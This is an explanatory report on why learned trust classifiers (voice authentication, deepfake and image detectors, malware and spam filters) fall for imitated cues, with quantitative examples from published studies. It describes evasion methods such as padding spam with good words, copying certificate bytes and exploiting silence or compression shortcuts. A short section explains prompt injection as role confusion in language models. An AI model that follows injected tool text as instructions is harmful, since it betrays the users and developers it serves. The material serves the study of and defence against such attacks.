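# Robustness of learned classifiers to imitated cues that trigger trust

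## What is a trust classifier, and what is an imitated cue?

A trust classifier is a trained model whose output decides whether a system treats an input as genuine, safe or authoritative. Examples include spam filters, malware filters, and detectors that check whether a voice or photograph came from a real person or camera rather than a program. A language model also acts as a trust classifier, though nobody builds it as a filter, because its behaviour when reading a web page or search results depends on which passages it treats as instructions and which sources it treats as believable.

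Trust classifiers use cues, which are measurable features of an input that change the classifier's score. Cues might include particular words in an email or the pitch and timbre of a voice. Genuine inputs tend to share certain cues, and training teaches the classifier to accept inputs that have them. But untrusted parties can often copy these cues to pass as trusted, and a cue copied for this purpose is an imitated cue. A classifier is robust to imitated cues to the extent that it still rejects untrusted inputs that contain them.

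### From a recording to a decision

Some banks, for example, identify telephone callers by voice. The telephone remains an important way for customers to reach their bank, according to ABA Banking Journal's *The voice fraud threat to banking* (2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, described voice identification at the bank Halifax in one of its decisions and noted that it doesn't suit every customer.

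Voice ID, a product that AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing arm) offered to call centres, checks callers' identities by their voices. A customer first enrols by speaking, and the system turns the speech into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. When someone later calls claiming to be that customer, Voice ID computes a new voiceprint from ten seconds of ordinary conversation, compares it with the one on file and produces a score between 0 and 100. It returns "authenticated" if the score reaches the threshold, which is 90 by default, and "not authenticated" if the score is lower.

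The call centre can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. A notice on that page gives May 20, 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, but Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced similar voice enrolment and verification for its own call-centre software, with a public preview from August 31, 2026.

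The system gives a recording *x* a score *s(x)*, accepts it when *s(x)* ≥ τ, and refuses it otherwise. Training shapes *s*, but a person picks the threshold τ and can change it without retraining.

A score of 90 means a 90% chance that the caller is the customer only if the score is calibrated. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, explains that if a model is calibrated, about 90% of the recordings to which it assigns a 90% probability of being genuine should turn out to be genuine. A detector can rank genuine recordings above fake ones very reliably and still be poorly calibrated.

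A high match score shows that two voiceprints are alike, but not that a living person produced the sound. Voice ID therefore had a separate risk score for recordings played down the line and for synthesised speech, but AWS returned it only when the call centre had switched on fraud detection. With speaker authentication alone, a caller passed or failed on the match score. Researchers call a classifier that detects such audio a spoofing countermeasure. It sorts recordings into *bona fide* (genuine) and *spoof*, with its own score and threshold.

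### Two errors and one threshold

A classifier with a threshold can go wrong in two ways. It can accept an untrusted input, and the share of untrusted inputs that it accepts is the false acceptance rate (FAR). Or it can refuse a genuine one, and the share of genuine inputs that it refuses is the false rejection rate (FRR). In symbols:

FAR(τ) = (untrusted inputs with *s(x)* ≥ τ) / (all untrusted inputs)

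FRR(τ) = (genuine inputs with *s(x)* < τ) / (all genuine inputs)

Suppose a bank tests its system on 1,000 calls from real customers and 200 from impostors, and tries three thresholds. The table uses invented counts.

| Threshold | Genuine calls refused (of 1,000) | FRR | Impostor calls accepted (of 200) | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 40 | 20% |
| 75 | 50 | 5% | 10 | 5% |
| 90 | 150 | 15% | 2 | 1% |

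When the bank raises the threshold, it rejects more impostors but also more customers. Only the threshold changes from row to row. To lower both error rates at once, the bank would need a better *s*, one that separates the two groups' scores more widely.

At a threshold of 75, both rates are 5%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). With real data the two rates are rarely exactly equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) uses the threshold where the gap between them is smallest and averages the two. That paper treats spoofs as the "positive" class, so its "false positives" are genuine speakers the detector rejected.

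The EER is useful for comparing detectors because it gives each one a single number, and nobody has to agree on a threshold first. It is less useful for predicting how a detector will perform at a bank, which has no particular reason to operate at the point where the two error rates are equal. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), a paper on identity checks by mobile phone, sets its threshold to refuse about 1% of genuine users, and cautions that a method with a low EER may still let many attacks through at such a setting. In the top row of the table, for example, the EER is 5% but one impostor in five gets in. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) instead fixes the FAR at 1% and measures the FRR, with voice identification at banks as its example. With the invented figures, that FRR is 15%,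 which means about one real customer in seven is refused.

Which row should the bank choose? That depends on what each error costs and on how often attacks arrive. The cost model in *QBFF* assumes that 95 recordings in 100 are genuine, and charges 1 for refusing a genuine speaker and 10 for accepting a spoof. The expected cost per call is then

0.95 × FRR × 1 + 0.05 × FAR × 10

and the middle threshold comes out cheapest, at about 0.07, against 0.11 for the lowest and 0.15 for the highest. Now suppose that word gets round among fraudsters and half of all calls are attacks. The weights become 0.5 and 5, and the threshold of 90 wins easily (about 0.13, against 0.28 for a threshold of 75 and 1.0 for 60). So the best threshold depends on a number that the attackers control.

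Impostors can also change the false acceptance rate. The FAR column covers only the 200 impostors in the test. If later impostors bring better copies of the customer's voice, their scores go up, and the false acceptance rate rises at every threshold while the false rejection rate stays the same. Any error rate on untrusted inputs depends on which inputs were tested.

Missing results can mislead as badly as outdated ones. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) tests 11 public detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, using a threshold carried over from other datasets. Because the new collection contains no genuine speech, the paper can report only the share of spoofs that each detector rejects, and a detector that rejected every recording would score 100%. The paper acknowledges that this is not a full security measurement.

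### The property, the cue and the label

The bank wants to know whether the speaker is the customer, but no microphone can measure that property. The system instead measures a cue, the similarity between two voiceprints. It works because the cue and the property agree in most calls, but they can disagree. A heavy cold weakens the cue even though the speaker is the customer, and a thief can produce a strong cue by playing a recording of the customer.

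The label is a third thing. It is the tag that somebody attached to each example in the training data, and it is the only one of the three that training directly rewards the model for predicting. In a dataset for spoof detection, "bona fide" records how a sound file came about: a human spoke, and no program synthesised or converted the voice. It doesn't record who is on the line or whether that person has any right to the account. A detector could predict the label perfectly and wave through an impostor who speaks in his own voice. (Catching him is the job of the voiceprint comparison.)

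Even when labels record the right thing, they don't determine which cues a model will use to predict them. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* using ASVspoof 2019, then the most established dataset for detecting synthetic speech. They trained a small neural network only on the length of the silence before the speech begins in each recording. It reached an EER of 15.1% on the test data, where random guessing gives 50%.

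Text-to-speech programs usually produce audio with no silence at either end, while the human recordings in the dataset had quite a lot. The length of silence therefore predicted the label, though it isn't part of what makes speech human. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the people who made the labels wanted to record. Müller and colleagues add that silence can also hold legitimate evidence, because it contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech synthesiser probably can't fake perfectly. They object only to the use of its duration, which an attacker can easily copy by adding a second of quiet to the start of a file.

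### Imitation, poisoning and ordinary error

A classifier can accept an untrusted input even when nobody has copied anything, for example because two people sound alike. The false acceptance rate traditionally measures this kind of natural error. *Measure biometric unlock security*, Android's guidance for phones that unlock by face, finger or voice, defines it as the rate at which a model accepts a randomly chosen wrong input. The Android Developers Blog (2018) pointed out that neither this rate nor the other classic error rate accounts for an attacker who is trying to get in.

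Android therefore uses two further rates. The spoof acceptance rate covers replays of a known good sample, such as a recording of the owner saying the unlocking phrase. The imposter acceptance rate covers mimicry, such as someone imitating the owner's tone and accent. For its strongest class of biometric unlock, Android limits natural errors to a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 but allows a spoof acceptance rate of up to 7%, which is 3,500 times as high.

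Voice systems show the same gap in practice. The speaker verifier in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) had a false acceptance rate of 0.01% in ordinary use, but it accepted clones from three voice-cloning systems at high rates. Ten to thirty minutes of the target's speech was enough to make the clones. The paper compares voiceprints by cosine similarity, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Two genuine recordings of one speaker typically score 0.6 to 0.8, and the attacks averaged above 0.55. A clone only had to score above the verifier's threshold, so it could pass without being a perfect copy.

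The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, which *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) defines as the proportion of adversarial attempts that fool the system. This rate means little without a stated budget, which is the number of tries or amount of change the attacker is allowed. If each try independently succeeds 7% of the time, an attacker with ten tries gets in about 52% of the time.

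Imitation also differs from tampering with the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or interferes with the model itself, before anyone uses it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. The taxonomy does not cover plain inaccuracy.

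Imitated cues are a form of evasion, a wider category that also includes changes to an image that no human eye would notice. Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations of evasion, against simple spam filters, to 2004. A backdoor attack spans training and use, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents it to the finished model. An imitator exploits a link between cue and trust that honest data already contained, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the link. Checking every training recording for sabotage would therefore protect a bank against poisoning but not against a cloned voice.

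### What the attacker knows

How hard it is to find a useful cue depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and design. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that studying white-box attacks lets researchers test a system against the worst case. They also include adaptive attacks in this category, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to defeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the architecture but not the trained parameters, or have data that resemble the training data.

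Attackers also differ in what they can do. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see either the decision alone or the decision and a score. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (2019) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker has this access. In a query-based attack, the attacker poses as an ordinary user, collects pairs of inputs and responses, and builds the attack from them. In a zero-query attack, the attacker has no access to the deployed model and works from a few sample inputs. The attacker can, for example, build an input that fools a different model and hope that it also fools the deployed one, which it often does.

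Someone who phones the bank has limited query access: they don't see the score, but they soon find out whether the call goes ahead. An imitator may not need even that. The bank chose the customer's voice as a cue because the customer naturally has it, so a thief with half an hour of the customer's podcast already has the cue and doesn't need to know what model the bank runs.

### Roles and prompt injection

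A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, which markers divide into roles. Roles are labelled sources such as system (the developer's standing instructions), user (the person typing) and tool (outside material such as a web page). System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool text as information rather than instructions. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it came from a trusted one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces it to models that identify the source of text by how it sounds.

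## Why do trained classifiers rely on cues that are easy to copy?

Training rewards a classifier for predicting the correct label, regardless of which cue it uses. If the genuine and untrusted examples in a dataset differ in some incidental way, the classifier will probably use that difference, and incidental differences are often easy to copy. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such cases under the term "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions, and they call the cue it relies on a shortcut feature.

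### How training produces a shortcut

In their simplest example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

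At least three rules would have sorted the training pictures: shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures showed that the researchers intended the network to use shape. The rule a network learns depends partly on its design. This one was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so it could easily use position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

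Datasets contain shortcuts because of the way people collect them. A trust classifier needs both genuine and untrusted examples, which usually come from different sources. For instance, genuine photographs might come from the web and fakes from an image generator in the laboratory. Each source leaves traces, such as a file format or a typical picture size, and those traces predict the label within the dataset.

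Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so recognising the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal that a classifier relies on easily copied cues. Researchers usually shuffle their data and hold some back as a test set, so the test scans come from the same hospitals and contain the same tokens as the training scans. A classifier that recognises hospitals can get the same score as one that recognises pneumonia. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help much, since the new examples contain the same cues.

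A classifier sometimes learns the intended cue as well as a shortcut, but training only requires a feature that separates the classes. Once a simple feature does this, there is little pressure to learn anything else. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, penalises wrong and hesitant predictions, so the loss is already low when the shortcut gives confident, correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues add that the standard training procedure favours simple functions. They also admit that it is hard to predict what will be "easy" for a given network, since that depends on the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

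### Faint patterns that really do predict the label

Besides visible cues, such as a metal token on an X-ray, classifiers use patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reached this conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They argued that the alterations change patterns that really do predict the label, whereas earlier work tended to treat the errors as flukes of high-dimensional data or of a limited training set.

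They give exact definitions. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f(x)* be the value of a feature on input *x*, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

E[*y* · *f(x)*] ≥ ρ

which means that on average it points towards the right label. It is robustly useful if this still holds when an adversary makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ. That is, for some γ > 0,

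E[min over δ in Δ of *y* · *f(x + δ)*] ≥ γ

A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can remove or reverse that correlation. Standard training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, and the loss does not measure whether the feature is robust.

In their experiments, Δ contains only changes too small for people to notice, but the definition allows any set. If the adversary may add a second of silence to the start of a recording, the length of the opening silence is a useful, non-robust feature of the ASVspoof recordings described earlier.

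To show that the invisible patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They might alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this throughout the dataset, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

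The new classifier labeled 63.3% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. On a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection, it got 87.9% right. Classifiers trained normally reached 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

In that version the researchers chose the false labels at random, so a little of the accuracy may have come from visible features that correlated with those labels. They therefore ran a stricter version in which they labelled every dog, say, a cat, and every cat a ship. The visible features then consistently point to the wrong class, so learning them can only lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

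Adversarial examples may also have causes other than predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of model weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws a distinction that is more useful for trust classifiers, between non-robust features that are artefacts of the dataset and faint ones that are closely tied to features people would recognise.

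A collection artefact can fail without any attacker. The hospital token stops helping when the scans come from a new hospital. A faint pattern with a real cause may keep working on new data until somebody deliberately removes or copies it. For example, generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, leave regular grid-like traces in the frequencies of their pictures (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024, *Fake or JPEG?*). Viewers would not notice these traces, but the traces come from how the generator enlarges an image, so a detector that uses them is responding to how the picture was made.

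### A calculation with two cues

A hypothetical example shows how much a copied shortcut can raise a classifier's trust in an input. Suppose half of all inputs are genuine and the classifier sees two cues. The intended cue is right 90% of the time for both genuine and fake inputs, and the shortcut is right 98% of the time. The two cues are independent given the label.

A "genuine" reading from the intended cue multiplies the odds that the input is genuine by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and one from the shortcut multiplies them by 0.98/0.02 = 49. Taking logarithms turns these factors into weights that can be added. The intended cue gets a weight of ln 9, about 2.2, and the shortcut gets ln 49, about 3.9. A "fake" reading contributes the same weight with a minus sign. A logistic classifier with enough training data would learn these weights, which are the best possible for that data.

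| Intended cue | Shortcut | Odds of genuine to fake | Probability of genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| genuine | genuine | 441 to 1 | 99.8% |
| fake | genuine | 49 to 9 | 84% |
| genuine | fake | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| fake | fake | 1 to 441 | 0.2% |

If an attacker copies only the shortcut, the intended cue will usually still indicate a fake, which puts the input in the second row. Its log-odds of being genuine are ln 49 − ln 9, so the classifier assigns it a probability of 49/58, or about 84%, of being genuine.

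With a threshold of 50%, the classifier accepts the first two rows and rejects the other two. The intended cue therefore changes the classifier's confidence but never its verdict. In an ordinary test, the classifier is 98% accurate, with a false acceptance rate of 2%. When every fake carries the copied shortcut, the false acceptance rate rises to 100%.

A threshold of 90% would help, because only inputs with both cues would pass. Of the fakes that copy the shortcut, only the 10% that also happen to look genuine on the intended cue would get in. But the false rejection rate would rise from 2% to 11.8%, and accuracy in the ordinary test would fall from 98% to 94%. A team that chose its threshold for accuracy on ordinary data would pick 50%, which fails completely under attack.

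Real cues are seldom independent, and a neural network may not learn the ideal weights. It may even ignore the weaker cue entirely. But in the example, training worked correctly. The shortcut gets the larger weight because it predicts better in the data, and how easily somebody could copy it doesn't affect the weights.

### Silence in voice recordings

The ASVspoof 2019 recordings are the best-documented case. The small network that reached an EER of 15.1% from the length of the opening silence showed only that the shortcut was available. Müller and colleagues tested whether proper detectors used it by cutting the silence from both ends of the test recordings. One of their detectors was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a recording step by step, trained on the original recordings. Its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when the silence was cut.

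That jump could be partly because the detector was never trained on trimmed recordings, so in other runs they removed the silence from the training recordings too.

| Detector | Recordings without silence | EER with silence | EER without silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | test only | 7.35% | 35.32% |
| LSTM | training and test | 8.33% | 27.28% |
| Convolutional network | training and test | 7.48% | 26.27% |
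| ResNet | training and test | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| RawNet2 | training | 3.61% | 15.50% |

Even after retraining, the first three detectors did worse on the speech itself than the tiny network had on the length of the silence alone. RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 ASVspoof competition, did better, but its error rate still rose about fourfold. Müller and colleagues also gave three of the detectors the duration of the silence as an extra input, but this didn't improve the results, presumably because the detectors could already extract it from the audio.

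The fakes had so little silence because developers of text-to-speech programs usually trim it from their training recordings. Arbitrary pauses make training harder. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the share of each recording that was silent. In ASVspoof 2019, it averaged about 40% for human speech and was much lower for most text-to-speech programs. Voice conversion, which changes one person's recorded speech into another person's voice, keeps the pauses of the original recording, so its share of silence was close to that of human speech.

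Trimming silence also removes any sounds it contains, so Müller and colleagues' experiments cannot fully separate the effect of its duration from the effect of its content. Zhang and colleagues masked the silent or the spoken parts of recordings and found that the share of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence mattered for detecting voice conversion.

The pattern is partly specific to one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also found less silence in synthetic speech in two other datasets, but with exceptions. Speech from Tacotron2, a text-to-speech system, had noticeably less silence than human speech in ASVspoof 2019 but about the same amount in a dataset called FAD. A detector that relied on the amount of silence would therefore catch Tacotron2 speech in ASVspoof 2019 and miss it in FAD.

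The speech programs in these studies are now several generations old, so the error rates are weak evidence about present detectors. The results are of historical interest because researchers had compared many published detectors on this dataset, using scores that partly measured the length of a pause.

### Compression in photographs

Detectors of generated images learned a similar shortcut from file formats. JPEG shrinks a photograph by discarding fine detail, which leaves slight traces in the pixels, while PNG stores every pixel exactly. Grommelt and colleagues found that in all six of the detector training and testing datasets they examined, most of the real photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the generated pictures were PNG files. In GenImage, one of the largest, most of the real photographs had a JPEG quality factor of 96, where lower numbers mean heavier compression.

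Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on GenImage and then compressed the generated test pictures. The detector began to classify them as real, even at a quality of 95. It might have treated compression as a sign of a real photograph, or it might have correctly relied on the traces that a generator leaves, which are fine detail that compression discards.

One test used real photographs of faces that had never been compressed, because these contain no generator traces for compression to destroy. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as real. After compression, it recognised 94.84% at a quality of 95 and all of them at a quality of 60, even though the photographs had lost detail. Compression should have made no difference if the detector looked only for generator traces, so the detector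 must have treated compression itself as a sign that a photograph was real.

Grommelt and colleagues found a second artefact, image size. The generators in GenImage produce pictures in a few fixed sizes, while photographs come in all sizes. After the researchers corrected for compression, the detectors made more mistakes on real photographs whose size matched the generated pictures from training. When the researchers corrected for both size and compression, the detectors' accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

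Many researchers now control for file format. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all the generated pictures in GenImage at JPEG quality 96 before testing, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every picture, real or generated, as a JPEG with the same settings. As another check, *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) retrained its detector on PNG files alone and reports consistently high performance on both PNG and JPEG versions of the same test pictures.

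The problem persists. *BIAS-ID* (2026), a framework for measuring such biases, finds that the scores of AIDE, a recent detector, drift towards "real" as compression increases. In realistic use, AIDE's classification would depend mostly on how compressed a picture is. B-Free, whose developers tried to reduce dataset bias, gave stable scores at low and moderate compression.

An extreme case comes from a September 2026 audit, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which tested several detectors on a public collection of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all JPEG files. The header of a JPEG file contains a quantisation table, a grid of numbers that sets how coarsely the file rounds off detail. Singh and colleagues read the headers of the first 250 files in each class. All the real faces had one table, with numbers adding up to 1,483, and all the generated faces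 had another, adding up to 375, so a program could sort these 500 files using only the tables.

The best detector had an AUC of 0.9961 on the faces. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real picture, so guessing would give 0.5. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, its AUC was 0.4563, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.59. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses every picture, which would remove any difference in compression between real and generated ones.

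That fits either a detector that relied on compression or one that recognizes only one old type of generator. Singh and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart without re-encoding both classes of faces identically and scoring them again, which they have not done. The detectors were also not trained on this collection, so the different headers show that a shortcut was available but not how much each detector used it. Singh and colleagues made the measurement only after a reviewer asked about compression, when the main experiments were finished.

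A biased test set can also mislead researchers about detectors that could not have learned the bias. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, examined methods that score pictures with existing models, without training on real and fake examples. On 1,500 GenImage pictures, one method appeared to improve under heavy compression, its AUC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. Zhou and Wang then removed a mismatch in file formats by saving all the pictures as JPEGs at quality 95 before compressing them further. About half of the apparent improvement disappeared, and most of the rest came from one generator, BigGAN. The mismatch had distorted the claim that the methods could withstand compression, even though removing it changed their AUC on undegraded pictures by no more than 0.01.

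### Certificates and packing in malware detection

A malware filter that inspects a program without running it has to judge it by the file's contents. Many malware writers "pack" their programs, compressing or encrypting the contents so that they unpack only when the program runs. Plenty of legitimate developers do this too, to save space or protect their code. But in the usual datasets, packed malware is much more common than packed legitimate software, so a classifier can do well by treating packing as a sign of malware.

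In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) varied this imbalance on purpose. They built six datasets of 8,792 Windows programs each, half packed malware and half legitimate software. The share of legitimate programs that were packed rose in steps from none in the first dataset to all in the sixth. They trained classifiers on each dataset and analyzed them with TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a classifier. This showed which features mattered most, and security experts then looked up those features in the files.

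In the first dataset, the leading feature was usually the string "QQSV", which is four bytes of ordinary machine instructions read as text. A common Microsoft compiler tends to produce these instructions. They appeared in about 69% of the legitimate programs but only 8% of the malware, because packing scrambles the bytes that would otherwise contain them.

Once some of the legitimate programs were packed too, the leading features changed to another shortcut, byte patterns from signing certificates. A software publisher can digitally sign a program, which attaches a certificate identifying the publisher to the file. In the third dataset, one such pattern appeared in 67% of the packed legitimate programs and 61% of the unpacked ones, but in only 4% of the malware. Certificate patterns were still the leading features in the sixth dataset, where every program was packed and packing could no longer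 separate the classes.

Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85 to 90% of the features TRUSTEE marked as important had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. A second type of classifier, XGBoost, gave much the same result on the same six datasets. When they trained XGBoost on EMBER, a separate collection of Windows programs, a single feature dominated each run, but it was a different feature each time.

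TRUSTEE's importance scores describe the small imitation tree, which may look simpler than the classifier it stands in for. None of the six datasets contained unpacked malware, so the study doesn't show how the classifiers would treat it. Mohammed and Zhang also did not try to fool the classifiers by adding the patterns to malware, so they give no attack success rate. They do show that the classifiers relied on easily recognised bytes, and the two-cue calculation suggests why that would be dangerous.

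### Are such cues always illegitimate?

JPEG compression, unlike some other shortcuts, is little more than a mistake in the data. It depends on how somebody saved a picture, not on whether a camera took it, and anyone can save a generated picture as a JPEG. Even the traces in the pixels are ambiguous, since Grommelt and colleagues note that diffusion models, now the common type of image generator, reproduce JPEG-like traces if their training pictures contained them.

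Silence is a harder case because its content, unlike its length, is good evidence of where a recording came from. Besides the background noise mentioned earlier, the pauses in human speech contain breathing, swallowing and small lip sounds. But some fakes contain real pauses, because two of the voice conversion methods in ASVspoof 2019 alter only the speech in a recording. Zhang and colleagues still saw small differences in these pauses, such as what looked like short bursts of noise.

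Certificates also carry real information. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the program and that nobody has changed it since. Most malware in the study had no certificate, and a filter can reasonably take that into account. But a feature that looks for a byte pattern only detects that the bytes are present. It doesn't verify the signature, although a computer could easily do so. A certificate copied from another program would fail verification, but it would contain the same bytes and so still count in the program's favor.

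In the calculation with two cues, a cue that is right 98% of the time gets a weight of ln 49 whether it is an artefact or real evidence, and copying it helps an attacker equally in both cases. Better data collection can remove cues that predict the label only by accident, as re-encoding does for JPEG. It would not remove certificate patterns, because signed programs really are less likely to be malware as long as malware authors don't copy the bytes.

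## How do attackers find and copy the cues?

To exploit a cue, such as the certificate bytes in a signed program, an attacker must find out which features the classifier counts in an input's favour, then add them to a harmful input without breaking it. Copying the features is often easier than finding them, because the attacker can use an additive attack, which adds trusted-looking material and leaves the harmful part unchanged.

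### Why adding is enough

Spam filters show the arithmetic most plainly. They usually score suspicion, so a high score means that a message is probably spam. A linear filter computes

S(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. The filter blocks the message if S is above a threshold t. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones.

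Each word contributes its weight regardless of what else is in the message. If a spam message scores S and the attacker adds words that each have weight −w, it takes (S − t)/w of them to bring the score down to the threshold t. The attacker can leave all the original words in the spam because the added words offset their weight.

In a naive Bayes filter, the weights are logarithms of odds, as in the earlier calculation with two cues. Suppose the filter puts the odds that a message is spam at 1,000 to 1, and the attacker knows five words that each appear five times as often in legitimate mail as in spam. Adding one of these words divides the odds by 5, so adding all five divides them by 3,125, to about 1 to 3. The filter is "naive" because it treats the five words as independent evidence, even if they are all office jargon that tends to occur together.

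A neural network isn't linear overall, but its first layer starts with the same sum. Each unit in that layer computes

hⱼ = g(bⱼ + Wⱼ₁x₁ + Wⱼ₂x₂ + … + Wⱼₙxₙ)

where g is a fixed curve such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Added features shift the total inside each unit just as they shift a linear filter's score.

The squeezing can even help the attacker. For example, a unit's output might rise when a file looks harmless, and the malicious features might contribute −2 to its total. On their own, they lower its output from 0 to tanh(−2), or −0.96. If the attacker adds features worth +5, the output becomes tanh(3), or 0.995. Without the malicious features it would have been tanh(5), or 0.9999, so they now lower the output by only 0.005.

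Later layers could in principle learn that a certain mixture of trusted-looking and malicious features means malware. But they would need training files that contain both, and malware that nobody has yet disguised doesn't provide them. (A monotone classifier, whose suspicion score can never fall when features are added, rules out the attack by design.)

### Good words in spam

Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words when Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how well this tactic could work. Their data came from Hotmail users who volunteered to label some of their mail as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. The filters had nearly 290,000 features, including words from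 the subject and body and details from the headers.

Lowd and Meek compared two kinds of linear spam filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, ignoring the other words. A maximum entropy filter, a logistic classifier, sets all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

Each filter's threshold was set so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Some of this high rate was labelling error, since users mislabel messages or disagree about what spam is. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, as expected, because with a more lenient threshold the attacker doesn't have to lower a message's spam score as much. At 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes did.

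Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold, which let them compare weights between the filters. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding any list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

They first tried attacks that need no access to the filter. One was to add words picked at random from a dictionary, but the average dictionary word made a message look more like spam. Spammers had been stuffing their messages with random words, and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

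Lowd and Meek took the most frequent words from 1987 Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and 1992 posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. These common words worked better but still not well, since the attacker needed about 850 to 2,100 of them, depending on the source and the filter.

The best method without feedback was to rank words by how much more often they appeared in one of these collections than in a public archive of recent spam. The Reuters list was the best against naive Bayes, where 112 words were enough, but the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735. The best list against maximum entropy took 149. An attacker who didn't know which filter was in use could have chosen the Usenet list and needed at most 257 words.

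An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages. Changing one word seldom changes the result for a blatant spam, so most tests would reveal nothing. Lowd and Meek instead started from a legitimate message and turned it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocked it. That message sits just above the threshold, so a single good word usually gets it through, and the attacker can test candidate words on it one by one. A slower version also ranks the good words by testing them against bad words of different strengths.

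The table shows how many words it took to get half the blocked spam through. The attacks without feedback use the best collection for each filter.

| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 898 | 0 | 845 | 0 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
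| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

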